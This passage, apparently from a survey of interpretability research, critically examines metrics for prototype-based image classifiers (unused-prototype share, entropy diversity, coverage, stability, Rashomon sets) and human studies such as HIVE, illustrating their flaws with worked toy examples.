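| ProtoVAE | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.335 |
| KMEx | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On CelebA, about 28 of ProtoPNet's 40 prototypes were not the closest prototype to any of the 162,770 training portraits. A user who studied all 40 would spend most of the time on prototypes with no portraits assigned to them. FLINT averaged 0.220 on the same dataset, but the standard deviation was 0.365, so its result depended heavily on the training run.

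Gautam and colleagues take ProtoVAE's near-zero scores as a sign that geometric constraints on the prototypes protect against ghosting. But the constraints were the same on all seven datasets, and ProtoVAE still has many unused prototypes on STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA, the only three where it used a ResNet34 encoder. The choice of encoder therefore seems at least as good an explanation, although three datasets are too few to confirm this.

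KMEx's counts of zero unused prototypes follow almost automatically from how k-means works. The algorithm assigns each training embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At the end, any centre that still has embeddings is the closest centre of its class to each of them. Each class has only five centres for hundreds or thousands of images, so an empty cluster is very unlikely.

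The guarantee can fail because k-means runs separately within each class, while the score uses the closest prototype from any class. Suppose class A has training points at 0, 2 and 10 on a line, and class B has points at 0.1 and 1.9. With two prototypes per class, k-means gives A centres at 1 and 10, and B centres at 0.1 and 1.9. The A points at 0 and 2 are closer to B prototypes than to the A prototype at 1, so that prototype is unused. This requires classes that overlap heavily. The classes were probably well separated in KMEx, since its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the black box's. Still, when Gautam and colleagues gave KMEx more prototypes on STL-10, which has only 500 training images per class, some went unused.

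KMEx also has an advantage because the score uses the same training images that determined its prototypes. Computing the score on held-out images would be fairer. *ProtoryNet* (2020), which classifies texts by matching their sentences to prototypes, counts matches in a validation set of Amazon reviews, where 92 of its 200 prototypes matched no sentence.

"Unused" is also misleading for some of these models. KMEx predicts from the nearest prototype alone, so a prototype that is never nearest doesn't affect any training prediction. But ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE pass all their similarity scores to a linear layer. If one prototype scores 4.0 on every image and another scores 3.9, and the layer weights them equally, the second is never the closest but contributes 49% of their combined total. The score would still count it as a ghost. To find prototypes that have no effect, an evaluator would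 have to delete each one and check whether predictions change.

Developers can also lower the unused share by deleting prototypes after training. *Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) proposes removing each prototype that is not the most similar one to any training image. Gautam and colleagues treat unused prototypes as a defect in transparency, while *Pantypes* uses their removal to choose the number of prototypes for each class. Both views are reasonable, since an unused prototype misleads only people who see it. But a pruned model has an unused share of zero by construction, so a paper should report the number of prototypes before and after pruning.

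### An entropy score for diversity

To measure how much prototypes differ, Gautam and colleagues compare each one with the whole set, including itself. They convert its similarities into shares that sum to one with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total. They then calculate the entropy H of the shares:

diversity score = (1 / (KL log KL)) Σₖ Σₗ H(softmax(s(pₖₗ, p₁₁), …, s(pₖₗ, p_KL))),

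where s is the similarity function. Dividing by log KL keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a prototype resembles only itself, its own share is near one and its entropy is near zero. Lower scores therefore mean more diversity.

The score uses each model's own similarity function, because a score based on distances would disadvantage models that compare vectors by dot product, such as FLINT, and one based on dot products would disadvantage the others. Gautam and colleagues therefore measure how well each model achieves diversity by its own definition. On CelebA, the scores were 0.948 for FLINT, 0.715 for ProtoPNet, 0.026 for KMEx and 0.014 for ProtoVAE. KMEx scored 0.000 on each of the other six datasets.

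The paper has no small worked example, so this one uses the toy model. With negative distance as the similarity, A1's similarities to itself, A2, B1 and B2 are 0, −1, −1 and −1.414. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.505, 0.186, 0.186 and 0.123, whose entropy is 1.228, or 0.886 after dividing by log 4. The other corners of the square have the same set of distances, so the whole model also scores 0.886, which is poor.

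Multiplying every coordinate by ten, including those of the inputs, changes no predictions, as with the average distance earlier. But A1's share of itself rises above 0.9999, and the score falls to about 0.0007, which is nearly perfect.

KMEx's scores of 0.000 may have the same cause. If 50 prototypes were all 15 units apart, the score would round to 0.000 regardless of what they represented. Distances that large are easy to reach in a 512-dimensional embedding, and the units are arbitrary.

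The similarity function matters just as much. If we leave the square at its original size but use ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula, with ε set to 0.0001, the score drops from 0.886 to about 0.004 although no prototype has moved. The logarithmic formula also puts a floor under the score, because its similarities approach zero at long distances instead of falling without limit. With the same ε, 50 prototypes can't score below about 0.013, however far apart they are. ProtoVAE uses this formula and scored 0.014 on MNIST, so its small deficit against KMEx's 0.000 there may not reflect any difference between their prototypes.

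Scores are easier to compare between ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE because both use the same formula. With that formula, a score of 0.715 for 40 prototypes is about what we would expect if each prototype had 13 near-identical copies. This is consistent with ProtoPNet's many unused prototypes on CelebA and suggests that the prototypes really did collapse.

Unused prototypes can distort the score too. In the original square, if no training input is nearest to B2, as before, moving B2 alone to (10, 10) leaves it unused and doesn't change the class of any training input. But the diversity score falls from 0.886 to about 0.507, which counts as a large improvement. Gautam and colleagues deliberately keep unused prototypes in the calculation because they may indicate a collapse. The toy model shows the opposite risk, that an unused prototype can make the set look diverse. If we leave B2 out, the other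 three prototypes score about 0.853 wherever B2 is.

*ProtoryNet* includes a training term that requires prototypes to stay a minimum distance apart. When a few prototypes are enough to cover the sentences, this term pushes the redundant ones away from every sentence.

In one experiment, the score does not match how diverse the prototypes look. Gautam and colleagues kept ProtoPNet's trained encoder and replaced its prototypes and classifier with KMEx's. On MNIST, they describe the new prototypes as drastically more diverse, especially for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7, but the score rose from 0.172 to 0.335, which indicates less diversity. The conversion changed the similarity function as well as the prototypes, so the two scores are on different scales.

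Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the score can only serve as an internal evaluation and that further analysis needs an external criterion. But they still rank the four models by it and plot them on a shared axis. A safer use is to compare versions of one model that share an encoder and similarity function, for example to choose the number of prototypes. Dividing all distances by the typical distance from an input to its nearest prototype would remove the effect of scale, and leaving out unused prototypes would remove the effect of B2.

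### Volume and coverage in the embedding

Prototypes can differ clearly from one another and still all lie in one small region of the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues trace this problem in ProtoVAE to its diversity penalty, which subtracts the class average from each prototype and pushes the resulting vectors towards unit length and right angles to one another. It follows that the penalty is smallest when any two prototypes of a class are √2 apart, however widely the class's data spread. This fits their observation that making the penalty 100 times stronger hardly changed the prototypes.

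Their model, PanVAE, replaces the penalty with one based on volume:

volume penalty = (1/K) Σₖ 1/√det(ΦₖᵀΦₖ),

where the columns of Φₖ are the prototypes of class k. The square root of the determinant is the volume of the slanted box that the prototype vectors span from the origin. In two dimensions, the box is a parallelogram. If two prototypes point in nearly the same direction, the parallelogram is thin and the penalty is large.

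On MNIST, Kjærsgaard and colleagues found that the resulting prototypes, called pantypes, included a left-leaning "1", a right-leaning "1" and a "1" with a horizontal base. The digit 9 varied less, and the penalty pushed one of its prototypes away from the data, which allowed the pruning rule to remove it.

However, the volume depends on where the prototypes lie relative to the origin as well as on how far apart they are. In the toy model, B1 and B2 span a parallelogram of area 1. Moving both one unit to the right doubles the area, although they are no further apart. A1 lies at the origin, so the A prototypes span zero area wherever A2 is. The penalty can therefore reward distance from the origin, which is an arbitrary point, and an evaluator needs separate measures to determine whether the prototypes represent the data.

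Kjærsgaard and colleagues use the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of clustering. Let sᵢ be the average distance between prototype i and the inputs assigned to it, and dᵢⱼ the distance between prototypes i and j. For k prototypes,

DB = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ + sⱼ)/dᵢⱼ.

A lower DB is better because it means inputs are close to their own prototype relative to the gaps between prototypes. If the toy inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, each prototype is on average 0.383 from its inputs and 1 from its nearest neighbour, so DB is about 0.77. Multiplying all coordinates by ten leaves this value unchanged, which is a clear advantage over the entropy score.

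| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.20 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.43 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| QuickDraw | 2.52 | 2.57 | 1.82 |
| CelebA | 27.09 | 1.58 | 1.37 |

PanVAE has the best average on every dataset. ProtoPNet's average of 27.09 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 27.23 over three runs, but values that high suggest that some prototypes almost coincided.

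A good index doesn't guarantee coverage, so Kjærsgaard and colleagues also take the 100 training images closest to each prototype and draw the smallest convex outline around all of them. They then compare its area with the area of the same kind of outline around the whole class. For the "bag" class of FashionMNIST, the selected images covered 77% of the class's area with PanVAE and 33% with ProtoVAE.

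This is a large difference, but it comes from one class, and the outlines are drawn on a two-dimensional projection of a 256-dimensional embedding. Such projections can stretch some regions and shrink others. A convex outline also counts the empty space inside it. In the toy model, inputs selected from the four corners of the square would give coverage near 100% even if most of the data were in the middle, far from every prototype.

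### Checking coverage in the input

All these measures depend on the embedding, and an encoder that ignores hats will place people with and without hats together. Image labels provide an outside check. CelebA labels each portrait with 40 yes/no attributes, so Gautam and colleagues represented each prototype by its nearest training image and counted how many attributes appeared among those images. ProtoPNet reached 32 attributes with 12 prototypes and never exceeded that with more, while KMEx's count kept growing as prototypes were added.

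Another test compared the correlations between attributes among the prototypes with those in the training set. If most portraits with lipstick also have long hair, the prototypes should show the same tendency. ProtoPNet's prototypes diverged most from the data, while those of ProtoVAE and KMEx came closer as the number of prototypes increased. FLINT improved more than any other model when given KMEx's prototypes, which suggests that its embedding contained variety that its own prototypes did not capture.

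The attribute count should be compared with a random baseline, because larger sets of portraits tend to show more attributes. An attribute found in 5% of portraits has a 46% chance of appearing at least once among 12 random portraits, and an 87% chance among 40. The count can also include attributes that a prototype doesn't represent, because it covers everything visible in the prototype's nearest image. For example, a portrait may include a hat even though the prototype responds only to the face.

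Kjærsgaard and colleagues apply a similar check to race labels in UTK Face, a set of about 20,000 face images. They record the race label of the test image nearest to each prototype and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution, where higher entropy now means more diversity. PanVAE scored 1.43 and ProtoVAE 1.26. The gap in accuracy between White men and Black women fell from 4.69 percentage points with ProtoVAE to 0.32 with PanVAE. Most of this narrowing came from accuracy for Black women rising from 91.67% to 94.90%, but accuracy for White men also fell, from 96.35% to 95.21%.

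The two label-based checks have different targets. Entropy is highest when every group has the same number of prototypes, whereas the correlation check gives higher scores when each group's share of the prototypes matches its share of the data. In UTK Face, White men make up 23% of the images and Black women 9%, so a set of prototypes that is ideal by one check would be flawed by the other. Evaluators have to decide whether "coverage" means equal or proportional representation before they calculate it.

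For birds, the labels can be body parts. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, match each prototype's highlighted region to the parts it overlaps. Their coverage score combines precision, the share of prototypes that match at least one part, with recall, the share of parts that at least one prototype matches:

coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One diversity score is 1 − (redundancy + imbalance)/2, where higher is better. Redundancy is the overlap between prototypes on the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are distributed among parts.

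| Model | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| DAPL with foreground training (Lin and Wright's model) | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |

PixPNet has the highest diversity and the lowest coverage, while ProtoPShare has good coverage and low diversity. A model can have high diversity and low coverage if few of its prototypes match a part but each of those matches a different one. For example, if three of a model's ten prototypes match three different bird parts out of 15, and the other seven match only the background, precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.2, so coverage is 0.24. No two prototypes share a part, so redundancy is zero. Imbalance over the 15 parts is 0.8 when measured with the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that Lin and Wright use. Diversity is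 therefore 0.6, which is higher than any value in the table.

Their own model has the best balance, but its foreground training penalises prototypes that respond to the background, and this penalty closely resembles the criterion behind the coverage score.

Evaluators without attribute labels can use classes as hidden subgroups. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) fit eight prototypes to examples from eight related animal classes, then test whether new images go to the prototype of the right class. Their method is post-hoc and forms prototypes from the relevance of internal features, but the test would also work for self-explainable models. With their preferred relevance method, this coverage score ranged from 56.4% to 71.3% across three networks, against 12.5% for guessing. Adding prototypes improved coverage but made the prototypes less stable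 when the data changed.

### When more diversity is worse

Extra prototypes can represent mistakes in the data. Dreyer and colleagues found mislabelled images in some ImageNet classes, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". A method designed for coverage will eventually give the tigers a prototype. A nearest-prototype classifier such as KMEx would then match other tigers to that prototype and label them as tiger cats.

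Whether such a prototype is harmful depends on its purpose. In the "carton" class, Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of cats sitting in boxes, and the network used the cats' features as evidence for "carton". With more prototypes, one represented this cluster. It would be a poor example for someone who wants to know what cartons look like, and removing it would make the explanation cleaner. But the explanation would also be less faithful, because the prototype accurately reveals a flaw in the model that an auditor would want to see.

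Background prototypes raise a similar problem. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) counts the images for which each prototype is the most influential, ranks the prototypes by that count, and discards any whose count is below 2% of its class's images. The three least influential prototypes that remained showed habitat instead of the animal. Retraining without them for three epochs barely reduced performance, so they made the gallery more varied but contributed little to the model's decisions. However, Lin and Wright got their best accuracy, 82.02%, when they tolerated a moderate amount of background. Removing every background prototype could therefore hide evidence the model uses.

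The kind of variety a method rewards also matters. Kjærsgaard and colleagues warn that pose and background can vary more than skin tone in photographs. A volume penalty could then favor prototypes that have different backdrops but all show the same demographic group. They used cropped and aligned faces to reduce this risk, so their improvement in racial diversity may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

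Some classes vary little. As Gautam and colleagues point out, people write "4" in more ways than "1", yet ProtoVAE gives each digit five prototypes. If a class has only one typical form, the extra prototypes have to duplicate it, move away from the data or represent tiny differences. K-means makes them represent tiny differences by splitting a compact cluster into five pieces. All five prototypes then have inputs assigned to them, so the share of unused prototypes is zero, even though one would have been enough.

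## Stability under noise and across retraining

When k-means splits one compact cluster into five prototypes, a tiny change to an image can switch which of the five is nearest. The class stays the same, but the user sees a different example. Researchers use "stability" and "robustness" for at least three requirements:

- A slightly altered input should receive nearly the same explanation.
- Replacing the pixels that an explanation marks as irrelevant should leave the prediction unchanged.
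- A model trained again from another random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples, should give the same explanations.

A model can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, a model whose explanations withstand noise may still learn entirely different prototypes when retrained.

### Slightly altered inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, introduced SENN, the locally linear network mentioned earlier. Its prediction is

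f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

where hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is its weight. A neural network computes the weights afresh for each input. If they changed sharply between nearly identical inputs, a user could not read them as the importance of the concepts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure how fast they change:

L(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

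where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x. This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If the weights move by 0.6 while the concept scores move by 0.2, the ratio is 3. For methods that explain raw features, x takes the place of h(x). For some data, no realistic input lies very close to x, so a weaker version searches only the neighbours in the dataset.

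SENN had much lower values than the post-hoc methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model around each input. The search for the worst x′ used gradients for SENN but only 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the others, so it could have missed worse cases for the post-hoc methods. This makes SENN's lead more convincing. But SENN's training penalises weights that don't match the local slope of the prediction, so it trains for something close to what the test measures. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.11% to 98.7%.

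The measure is harder to use for comparing two SENNs with learned concepts. Multiplying every concept score by ten and dividing every weight by ten leaves all the products and predictions unchanged, but L falls by a factor of 100.

An explanation that never changes has a perfect L of zero. A bird classifier that displayed "it has feathers" beside every photograph would achieve this. So would an ordinary linear model, whose constant weights describe its computation exactly. In SENN the weights take part in the prediction, so constant weights make the model linear in its concepts. But a designer could use a black box's class score as one "concept" and fix its weight at 1. The model would then be as accurate as the black box, and its explanations would be perfectly stable but show only that the class score is high.

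Near a class boundary, a good explanation may have to be unstable. In the toy model, the inputs (0.49, 0.3) and (0.51, 0.3) are 0.02 apart and belong to different classes. If the explanation is the position of the nearest prototype, it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is 50 times the distance between the inputs. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the boundary from opposite sides, but the explanation should change because the class does. The inputs (0.2, 0.49) and (0.2, 0.51) also have a ratio of 50, but there the explanation switches from A1 to A2 because of a coordinate that doesn't affect the class. L doesn't distinguish this switch from the necessary change.

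The format of the explanation also affects the ratio. If the display listed all four squared distances, each would change by 0.02 and the ratio for either pair would be 2. There is no universal cut-off for an acceptable value, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), says that a reasonable value depends on the application.

### ProtoScore's continuity

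Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, propose ProtoScore, a set of metrics for prototype models that they test on time series such as heartbeats. For continuity, they add random noise to each input xᵢ to get xᵢ′, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of values. They then compare the nearest prototype p before and after:

continuity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ‖p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)‖).

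The score is 1 if every input keeps the same prototype when noise is added. Like Huang and colleagues' stability score for bird parts, it uses random noise, so it measures typical rather than worst-case behaviour.

Suppose the toy inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 4% of the inputs cross the class boundary, and about 4% cross the line between the upper and lower prototypes. The nearest prototype moves by 0.079 on average, and continuity is 0.92. Half of the shortfall from 1 comes from inputs whose class changed, so evaluators should report those inputs separately.

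A model gets a perfect continuity score if it has only one prototype or if all its prototypes are in the same place. Monke and colleagues also report a perfect score for a poor classifier. They trained MSP, a model that learns its prototypes together with its encoder and classifier, on sensor records from semiconductor manufacturing, of which 10.7% in the training set were abnormal. After one pass through the data, when MSP classified worst, its continuity was 1.00 and its classification loss was 0.37. Giving every record a 10.7% chance of being abnormal would yield a loss of about 0.34, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing about the classes. After 30 passes, the loss was 0.00 and continuity was 0.23. Continuity did not fall steadily in between; it was 0.65 after 10 passes and 0.93 after 15.

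### Replacing the irrelevant pixels

Gautam and colleagues assess robustness in their KMEx paper with a relevance-ordering curve:

1. A relevance method scores every pixel of a test image.
2. The evaluator sorts the pixels from least to most relevant.
3. Starting with the least relevant, the evaluator replaces more and more pixels with white noise. At each step, the model gives a new probability for the class it originally predicted.
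4. The evaluator plots this probability against the share of pixels replaced and calculates the area under the curve.

Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 after replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.625. A large area is meant to show that the prediction holds as long as the relevant pixels remain.

This procedure computes each map only once and never compares two explanations, so it doesn't test whether explanations are stable. It is closer to the sufficiency test, repeated for explanations of every size.

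The table gives average areas over 100 test images for three of the seven datasets.

| Model | MNIST | QuickDraw | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (black box) | 0.397 | 0.688 | 0.671 |
| KMEx | 0.401 | 0.686 | 0.616 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.572 | 0.667 | 0.698 |
| ProtoVAE | 0.200 | 0.129 | 0.832 |
| FLINT | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.484 |

ProtoVAE has the best area on CelebA and the second worst on both MNIST and QuickDraw. Its smaller encoder on MNIST can't fully explain the difference, because it used ResNet34 on both QuickDraw and CelebA.

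These areas depend heavily on how confident a model is and how well it tolerates noise. A model that is guessing gives each class a probability of about 0.1 on MNIST and QuickDraw, which have ten classes, and 0.5 on CelebA, which has two. All three of FLINT's areas are close to these levels, and Gautam and colleagues describe its curves as relatively flat. FLINT must therefore have given its predicted class a low probability even before any noise was added, although it classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. The test can reveal little about FLINT's maps because that probability could hardly fall further.

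Like the sufficiency and necessity gaps, these areas need a random baseline. If replacing pixels in random order gave an area of 0.325 in the earlier example, the map would add 0.30. Another model with an area of 0.65 and a baseline of 0.60 would rank higher by area alone, although its map would add only 0.05.

Gautam and colleagues plot random baselines for three datasets but don't subtract them from the areas under the curves. On MNIST, ProtoVAE's curve stays below its own baseline, so replacing the pixels its maps rank as least relevant harms its predictions more than replacing random ones. This may be because empty space also matters to the prediction. A few bright dots across the gap at the top of a "4" can make it resemble a "9", but a map that highlights only the strokes would rank that gap as irrelevant.

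The choice of noise can change the area just as much. Most of an MNIST image is black, so if the evaluator replaced pixels with black instead of white noise, a map that ranked the background lowest would leave the image unchanged for most of the test, and the area would be high. With white noise, the same map produces a digit surrounded by speckles, which the model never saw in training. An evaluator should try several replacements and check whether the ranking of models stays the same.

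The relevance method also differs between rows of the table. The black box's maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation starting from the class probability, while the self-explainable models use a variant that starts from the similarity to the nearest prototype. KMEx and the black box share an encoder, and their areas are almost equal on MNIST but differ by 0.055 on CelebA. Either the new classifier or the different starting point could explain the difference on CelebA, and running both methods on the same model would help to tell which.

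The similarity formula also has an effect. When Gautam and colleagues varied it within KMEx, plain distances and dot products gave the best areas, while formulas that level off at long distances, including ProtoPNet's, did worse.

Gautam and colleagues call the differences between KMEx and the black box statistically significant, given standard deviations of 0.000. Areas for 100 different images would hardly be that uniform, so the deviations probably measure variation across repeated runs of the calculation. They don't show that the differences would hold for a new set of images.

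### Another random seed

ProtoScore's consistency metric compares a model with others trained under the same conditions. Prototypes from different models live in different embedding spaces, so Monke and colleagues use each new model's decoder to turn its prototypes back into inputs, then pass these through the original model's encoder. They pair prototypes that belong to the same cluster and compute

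consistency = exp(−(1/(M × R)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖pᵢ − pᵢⱼ‖),

where M is the number of prototypes, R is the number of new models, pᵢ is an original prototype and pᵢⱼ is its counterpart from new model j.

Suppose every retrained prototype in the toy model lands 0.1 from its counterpart. Consistency is then exp(−0.1), or 0.90. Like the entropy score for diversity, this value depends on the arbitrary scale of the embedding. Multiplying every coordinate by ten would lower it to exp(−1), or 0.37, and dividing by 100 would raise it to 0.999. Continuity also depends on the scale, and the same tenfold multiplication would lower its value in the earlier example from 0.92 to 0.45.

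Monke and colleagues describe the distances in both scores as normalised, but the printed formulas use raw distances. Comparing models therefore requires checking which distances the published code uses. One way to normalise raw distances is to divide them by the average distance between the original prototypes. In the toy model this gives 0.1/1.14, or about 0.09, at any scale.

Without a fixed scale, comparisons between methods are doubtful. Monke and colleagues compare MSP with MAP, which clusters the embeddings of a separately trained autoencoder. On most datasets MAP's embeddings have 20 dimensions and MSP's have four, so typical distances could differ between the two methods for reasons unrelated to retraining.

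An inaccurate decoder can also lower the score. On the semiconductor data, MAP's consistency rose from 0.28 after one training pass to 0.79 after 20, while its reconstruction loss fell from 1.52 to 0.32. Some of the early disagreement between models may have been decoding error. Evaluators could estimate this error by decoding the original model's prototypes and encoding them again with the same model. Any distance from the originals must come from the decoding and encoding.

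Monke and colleagues also base consistency on the principle that two models with the same outputs should give the same explanations, whatever their architecture. This is the model assumption, and removing A2 and B2 from the toy model has already shown that it can fail.

### Many equally accurate models

Several models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

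R = {f in F such that loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε},

where F is the family of models under consideration, f* is the best of them and ε is the extra loss the researcher will tolerate.

Finding this set for a whole image network is intractable. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, therefore train one ProtoPNet, fix its backbone and prototypes, and vary only the last-layer weights. Each prototype may count only towards its own class. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

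loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where the matrix H records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The weights with a loss below a chosen limit then form an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means slicing the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If the slice is empty, no model in the set can do without the prototype.

If two prototypes have identical similarity scores on every training image, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, so weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same outputs but three different explanations. Something similar happened in one of Donnelly and colleagues' models, where removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two were fairly different. Across three image datasets and six backbones, their method removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model with little or no loss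 of test accuracy.

Equally accurate models can give different explanations, often because the data don't determine which evidence a model must use. This disagreement isn't a fault in itself, but it is misleading to present one model's reasons as the only ones the data support. If a clinic shows a patient one model's evidence for a diagnosis, it should also tell the patient whether an equally accurate model would have used different evidence.

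The choice between such models can still matter a great deal. Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that learned to look for the squares. They then asked 31 people to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, and validation accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The training data supported both a model that relied on these prototypes and one that didn't, so choosing between them required people who knew that the squares weren't part of the birds.

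Removing some prototypes hurts accuracy much more than removing others. In a model that classifies skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues judged 10 of the 21 prototypes to be duplicates or to focus on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method indicated that the tenth could not be removed, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

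A model's developers could report this for every prototype. It follows from the ellipsoid that the weight of prototype j can range over

wⱼ* ± √(2 × (loss limit − loss(w*)) × (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

If the range includes zero, an equally good model exists that doesn't use that prototype. The ranges apply to one prototype at a time, so each of two duplicates could be unnecessary even if removing both would make the model much worse. They also depend on the loss limit, since a higher limit makes more prototypes unnecessary.

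Because Donnelly and colleagues keep the backbone and prototypes fixed, their sets leave out most of the variety that a new random seed can produce. Retraining changes the embedding and the prototypes as well as the weights, so another equally accurate model might not contain the indispensable skin-lesion prototype.

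## Usefulness: do explanations help people predict, check or choose?

The 31 people who removed prototypes that focused on coloured squares used a model's explanations to repair it. Scores for faithfulness, diversity and stability can't tell a developer whether users will manage such a task. Researchers call an explanation "useful" in at least four senses:

- People prefer it to another explanation, or to none.
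- It helps them predict what the model will do with other inputs.
- It helps them notice when a prediction is wrong.
- It helps them make better decisions than they would with the prediction alone.

People can prefer an explanation that makes them miss more of a model's errors. Suppose volunteers on a bird survey review 100 identifications by a classifier, 20 of them wrong. At first they see only the species name and a confidence score, and they reject 12 of the wrong identifications and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The designer then also shows them the bird's head beside a similar head from a training photograph. Nine in ten volunteers prefer the new version. But the species that the classifier confuses have similar heads, so the match looks good even when the identification is wrong. The volunteers now reject only 5 of the wrong identifications and 2 of the correct ones.

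They now catch 25% of errors, down from 60%, and 16% of the records they accept are wrong, up from 10%. Their overall accuracy barely reflects this change, falling only from 84% to 83%. The explanation could still be perfectly faithful, if the classifier did match the heads.

### HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can check predictions with the help of explanations. It covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps: GradCAM, which is post-hoc, and BagNet, a self-explainable model that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning. In the main comparison, all four methods classified birds, and the species names were hidden so that participants had to rely on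 the explanations.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The last column of the table is the first figure minus the second.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
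| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Someone who accepted everything would score 100% in the first column, so the difference is more informative. ProtoPNet's explanations seem to have helped a little, but ProtoTree's difference could easily be due to chance.

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe whatever an explanation appears to support. The results fit that account but can't establish it, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and such a group might have accepted just as many. Kim and colleagues left this group out because, with the species names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. HIVE therefore can't show whether explanations make people catch fewer errors, as they did in the invented bird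 survey. A study could test this by giving two groups the species name and a confidence score, and showing explanations to only one of them.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model's prediction was correct, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, success fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues report no figures for wrong predictions by ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so ProtoPNet's 54.5% is weak evidence that it helps people catch errors. A participant could do well by picking the species with the best-looking matches, but this is roughly how the model chooses, so it would lead them to the same wrong answers.

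The participants also saw simplified explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights, but the studies showed mainly the matched patches. ProtoTree can make up to ten decisions in a row, but participants made only the last two. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so general difficulty with decision trees doesn't explain the poor results for ProtoTree.

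*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and sorts prototypes by class, unlike many part-prototype models, and that people answer unreliably when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The complaint about hidden values is fair, since a user who can't see the scores can't follow how the model adds them up. The complaint about sorting applies more to models with shared prototypes, such as ProtoPool, than to ProtoPNet.

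Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, so patches that the model scored as similar often didn't look similar to participants. The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. Kim and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither statistically significant, and concluded that the model's similarity scores differ from people's judgments. Their wording implies that a negative value would indicate agreement, probably because they gave the model's best match rank 1. The p-values fit a calculation with only ten points, where even −0.6 would not be significant, so the test was too small to establish a difference, though there may be one.

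At the end, Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to choose it over the one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. Participants would therefore give up the most accuracy for explanations in high-risk uses, even though the explanations had been little help in finding mistakes. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned their scores.

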